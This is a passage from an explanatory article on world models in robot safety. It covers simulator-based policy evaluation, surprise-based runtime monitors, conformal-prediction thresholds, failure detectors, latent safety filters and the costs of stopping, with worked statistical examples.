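Developers also use world models as learned simulators. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. This is cheaper than running a real robot, and it allows tests that would be dangerous in reality, such as putting a child's hand next to a hot pan. Google DeepMind has used a version of its Veo video model to evaluate robot policies and test their safety.

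A simulator that turns failures into successes will make a policy look better than it is. If the real success rate is *s*, and the simulator turns a share *h* of failures into successes without making the opposite error, then

apparent success rate = *s* + *h* × (1 − *s*)

With *h* = 0.5, policies that actually succeed 60% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. The simulator still ranks them correctly, so it could help a developer choose between them. But if it hid accidents as often as other failures, it would halve the apparent accident rate, which matters if the robot is allowed to break only one cup in 1,000 fetches.

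The simulator can even rank policies incorrectly if *h* differs between them. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and misses by a wide margin when it fails, so the simulator counts only 10% of its failures as successes. Another succeeds 50% of the time but usually misses narrowly, so the simulator counts 60% of its failures as successes. In simulation, they would appear to succeed 64% and 80% of the time, and the developer would choose the second policy even though it is worse.

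A simulator's accuracy also depends on whether a person or a policy controls the robot. Duan and colleagues included 60 recordings in which a policy, π0.5, controlled the AgiBot robot, with hesitations and corrections that differ from a person's movements. On these, IRASim scored 62 for outcomes and Ctrl-World scored 27, although the two scored similarly on full recordings of human control (42 and 38). A developer who wants to evaluate policies should therefore test the simulator on movements that policies produce. However, this test replayed recorded actions, so it did not cover what happens when a policy reacts to the simulator's generated images and an error in one image can change the next action.

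*GigaWorld-1*, a study of world models used to evaluate robot policies, concludes that long-term consistency and accurate responses to robot commands matter more than short-term realism. In Veo 3's videos, a process usually stopped when something hid it from view. This is a particular concern for safety tests, because a simulator with the same weakness could fail to show a pan overheating while the robot is looking elsewhere. DeepMind's adapted version may behave differently, so a tester would have to check.

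Before trusting a simulator's accident rate, a tester can replay real accidents and near misses in it and count how many come out as harmless. Even if the simulator gets all of 60 independent failures right, it could still miss up to 5% of failures of that kind, by the rule of three.

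## Using surprise as a warning while a robot is working

Some failures will get past any test done beforehand, so a robot also needs a way to notice trouble while it works. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot at work and raises an alarm or changes its behaviour. A monitor based on surprise repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** The world model takes recent observations and the robot's next actions, and predicts what the sensors will report.
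2. **Compare.** Once the robot has moved, the monitor measures the gap between the prediction and the sensors' report.
3. **Apply a threshold.** If the gap is too large, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. **Respond.** The robot slows down, stops, backs away or asks for help.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) follows the first three steps with DreamerV3, a world model that learns alongside a policy. The error stayed almost flat after training, so a simple threshold was enough to detect abnormal situations. The design assumes that a large error also means the policy can't handle the situation, since the policy and the world model learned from the same data.

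### Unexpected events and impossible ones

In a laboratory test, a high surprise score is correct when a video breaks the laws of physics. A working robot encounters only physically possible events, so a high score means that its model was wrong, lacked some information or received bad data from a sensor. For example, the model might fail to predict that the arm will hit a glass door, that a jug will slip in the gripper, or that a balloon will rise when released.

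Good results on impossible videos therefore don't show how well a monitor will work in practice. A model that predicts with high confidence that unsupported objects will fall would do well on those videos but raise false alarms at floating balloons. A tester should add events that are unusual but possible, such as a clear plastic sheet in front of the cup or a cup with a lead weight inside.

The robot needs to notice that something unexpected has happened, recognise which of its predictions it can no longer rely on, and choose a safe response. These abilities are separate, as some examples show:

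| Event | Surprise score | Predictions in doubt | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts past the counter | High | Those about the balloon | Carry on, keeping clear of it |
| The arm touches a glass door | High | Any that treat the space ahead as empty | Stop pushing and back away slowly |
| A full jug starts to slip | High | Those about the jug's weight and the grip | Lower the jug onto the counter |
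| A child reaches for a hot pan, as the model predicted | Low | None | Keep the arm away and sound a warning |

Surprise does not help with the child and the pan, because the surprise score does not rise when the model correctly predicts a danger. The robot needs a separate way to judge which outcomes are harmful.

A high surprise score also does not identify what has changed. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on normal runs of a simulated block-pushing task. The model's uncertainty generally rose both when they changed the block's colour and when they reduced its friction. Only the friction change affects how far a push moves the block, though a new colour may still confuse the policy.

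### False alarms when hazards are rare

Suppose a monitor checks the kitchen once a second for eight hours, which makes 28,800 checks. Only one of them involves a real hazard, and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it. The share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in eight hours | Share of alarms that are real |
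|---|---|---|
| 1% | 288 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3 | 24% |

Even a monitor that correctly classifies 99.99% of ordinary moments gives about three false alarms for each real one. The fixed threshold that Hristov and colleagues applied to V-JEPA 2 flagged 69% of clips showing physically possible events, so it is far from usable.

The table somewhat overstates the number of interruptions because neighbouring checks are not independent. A balloon that stays in view for ten seconds might cause ten alarms in a row but only one stop.

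How much false alarms matter depends on what each one triggers. If each of the 288 makes the arm slow down for half a second, the robot loses less than two and a half minutes a day. If each one calls a person, that person will probably start ignoring them. Developers may also weaken the response to avoid needless stops, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking by a second.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

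Many recent monitors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a sample of normal runs. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Have the robot complete the task normally *N* times, and record the highest surprise score in each run.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the *N* scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α) × (*N* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
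4. Raise an alarm if the score in a new run goes above the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new run is normal and is done under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the runs, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This holds however bad the world model is, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

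The guarantee covers only false alarms on normal runs. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it and still miss about 95% of failures.

The guarantee also applies to a whole run, not to each check. A robot that makes 480 one-minute fetches in eight hours could have 24 false alarms a day at α = 5%. To keep the average to one a day, α would have to be about 0.2%. That requires at least 479 normal runs, because with fewer, the position in step 3 would lie beyond the end of the list.

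Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the task. They take the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin, so a score that is normal while the gripper closes can cause an alarm while the arm moves through empty space.

#### When conditions change

The guarantee no longer holds when new runs stop resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors, a changed environment and changes in operator behavior as possible causes. A robot is also more likely to need a monitor when these things happen.

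Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, set thresholds for a two-armed robot under familiar conditions, then changed the starting scene. In a towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In a spill-cleaning task, they supplied a green towel, although the robot had trained only with white and grey ones. Most of the scoring methods became less accurate, and some flagged almost every run, including successful ones.

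Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. They could also set new thresholds using successful runs from the changed scenes, but a robot in a situation nobody planned for has no such runs.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

FAIL-Detect, a detector developed by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs and gives high scores to observations or actions unlike the ones in those runs. They tried several versions of the score and measured balanced accuracy across failed and successful runs. The best version in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A developer who had to choose one version in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

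A detector with these figures would raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot makes 480 fetches a day, five of them fail, and the detector correctly classifies 76% of the failures and 76% of the successes. Each day it would miss about one failure and raise 114 false alarms.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which make no predictions to compare with sensor readings. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, uses the policy's internal features to estimate whether the current run will fail. The paper measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. In simulation, one version averaged 81% on the kinds of task it was trained on. On new kinds, it averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best earlier method. The detector adds less than a millisecond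 to each decision.

The results were worse after larger changes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the same method on a real robot arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught:

| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every run as a failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
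| Original detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Detector trained and calibrated with altered scenes and instructions | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The original detector scored lower than an alarm that is always on. That comparison is a little unfair because more than half of the runs failed, which favours a constant alarm, and because the detectors' scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds. Adding altered runs helped with both policies, but Rajaprakash and colleagues state that doing so does not restore the conformal guarantee. The detector could still fail under changes unlike those in the added runs.

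#### Using a world model's predictions

A world model can help warn of failure even if its prediction error is a poor warning sign. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, trained a new action-conditioned predictor for the visual encoder from V-JEPA 2-AC. A second network uses the predicted representations to estimate, throughout a run, whether the robot will fail. They trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures.

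| Simulated tasks | Average length in steps | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 94% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 80% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 78% |

Accuracy was lower on the longer tasks, although these also differed in other ways, such as requiring the robot to move around a house. Zhang and colleagues report results for the threshold that worked best, so the figures are somewhat too high. On real robots, the ROC-AUC was between 87% and 93% in three of four settings.

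A version that judged each moment separately scored only 50% to 59% on the real robots. The same picture can mean different things at different times. A cup on the counter is normal before the arm grasps it, a sign of failure after the arm has tried to lift it, and a sign of success after the arm has put it down.

Most of these tests define failure as not completing the task, so a robot that knocks a glass off the counter and then delivers the cup would count as a success. To test a safety monitor, the tester would have to relabel the runs by whether anything harmful happened.

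### Safety filters that plan inside a world model

A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it and substitutes another if the action looks dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposes doing this inside a world model's latent representation. A classifier first learns from labelled examples to give each state a margin, which is negative if the state is a failure, such as a spilled drink. The system then learns a safety value:

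V(state) = the smaller of margin(state) and the highest V(next state) that any action can reach

Suppose a box is leaning on a cup at the edge of the counter. Nothing has fallen yet, so the margin is positive. But if every available action ends with the cup on the floor, V is negative. The filter uses the world model to predict the state after the policy's next action. If V for that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

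The values are reliable only if the world model behind them is accurate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model had no training data from inside a forbidden zone. When the car's path led into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter using that prediction would have let the car drive in.

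Their own filter, UNISafe, treats uncertainty as a hazard. Several networks predict the next state, and the filter measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold, the state counts as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid it. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

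| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. It also intervened more often than the filter that ignores uncertainty (38%, compared with 7%). Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower on a real robot arm playing Jenga, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the other filter.

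### Models that are confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors they don't share. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies this in world models of the type used by Dreamer. The models started in unfamiliar states of four simulated control tasks and predicted 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions appeared to drift towards familiar states, where the networks agree. When the models received new observations at every step, the initially high error fell. A monitor should therefore measure the model's uncertainty and also compare its predictions with what happens.

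Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that uses surprise as a warning. In one test, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, but the gap between the predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch. When this gap grows, Cao and Bansal's filter considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. In the test, it steered the car away in time.

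The width of that range comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts α after every step:

new α = old α + λ × (target − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the latest error fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the range, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss. This method keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when conditions change, but all the misses could come during the few seconds when the robot is in danger. Cao and Bansal also cap the range, and their guarantee for the capped version again holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs.

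Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs divided among four filters. The runs replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally dropped the tomato outside the bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many of these failing runs as the best rival filter. The tests did not cover how a policy would behave after the filter intervened on the real arm.

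### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that relies on prediction error cannot react until a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late. In another of Cao and Bansal's simulations, an arm carried a globe past a vase, and a filter that could not adapt intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. In *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper or the policy had frozen, although some of the alarms in simulation may have come before the failure.

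Wang, Cheng and colleagues say in their survey that the signal has to arrive within the control period, the time between one command and the next. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres between checks made once a second. Cao and Bansal's real robot made 15 decisions a second, and at that rate the same arm would travel about three centimetres between checks. Their filter took 40 of the 67 milliseconds available for each decision.

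More frequent checks make false alarms harder to control. If 0.01% of checks raised a false alarm, a robot checking once a second would produce about three false alarms in eight hours. At 15 checks a second, it would make 432,000 checks in that time and produce about 43 false alarms.

Some methods are too slow to use while a robot is working. Xu and colleagues measured one that generates 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they are consistent with the previous ones. It took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own best score took about 0.04 seconds to compute.

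A tester should therefore record how long before the harm each alarm came, and compare this with the time the robot needs to respond. If the alarm comes 0.2 seconds before the cup goes over the edge and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the alarm should count as a miss.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping is not always safe. A robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may leave it above a child, and a walking robot may fall over if it cuts the power to its legs. Moving to a supposedly safer place can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

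Too much caution can also leave a robot stuck. When Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the world model's predictions or delayed its images in the vase task, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they tested. But it repeatedly classed the arm's situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled before finishing. They argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure because the robot can still continue, but can't undo a broken vase. This is reasonable for a vase on a table, but less so when stalling is itself dangerous, for example if the robot blocks a fire exit.

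*EWAM* (2026) instead has the robot return to the nearest stable state in its recent history. This could help after a missed grasp, but it can't undo a spill, and the arm could hit a person who has moved into the space it just left.

The robot's response to an alarm therefore needs its own tests. A tester can deliberately trigger the alarm at many points in a task, including while the arm is holding a full pan, and count how often the response causes harm. These tests also show the consequences of a false alarm.

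### Combining imperfect monitors

A monitor that catches 60% of accidents in time helps, but it is not enough to make a dangerous robot safe. Suppose a robot would have ten accidents in 10,000 fetches without a monitor. One monitor catches 60% of them and another catches 50%. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the accidents, leaving two. If the second catches only accidents that the first also catches, four remain. The robot also gets false alarms from both monitors.

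Combining monitors helps most when they fail in different situations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which has one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress. A stalled robot can issue consistent commands, so the first detector alone would miss it.

Using different sensors also helps. *EWAM* raises an alarm if the system is more than 85% confident of its grasp but the contact force is below 0.15 newtons. This could catch a hallucinated grasp that the camera and the world model both miss. Other protections need no predictions. For example, a low speed limit reduces the harm from hitting a glass door even if every camera-based monitor misses the door.

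Two monitors that share a camera or a world model may miss the same failures. A tester can check for this by staging the same set of failures with each monitor on alone and then with all of them on, and counting the failures that no monitor catches each time. The set should include faults in shared parts, such as a smeared lens or a delayed image.
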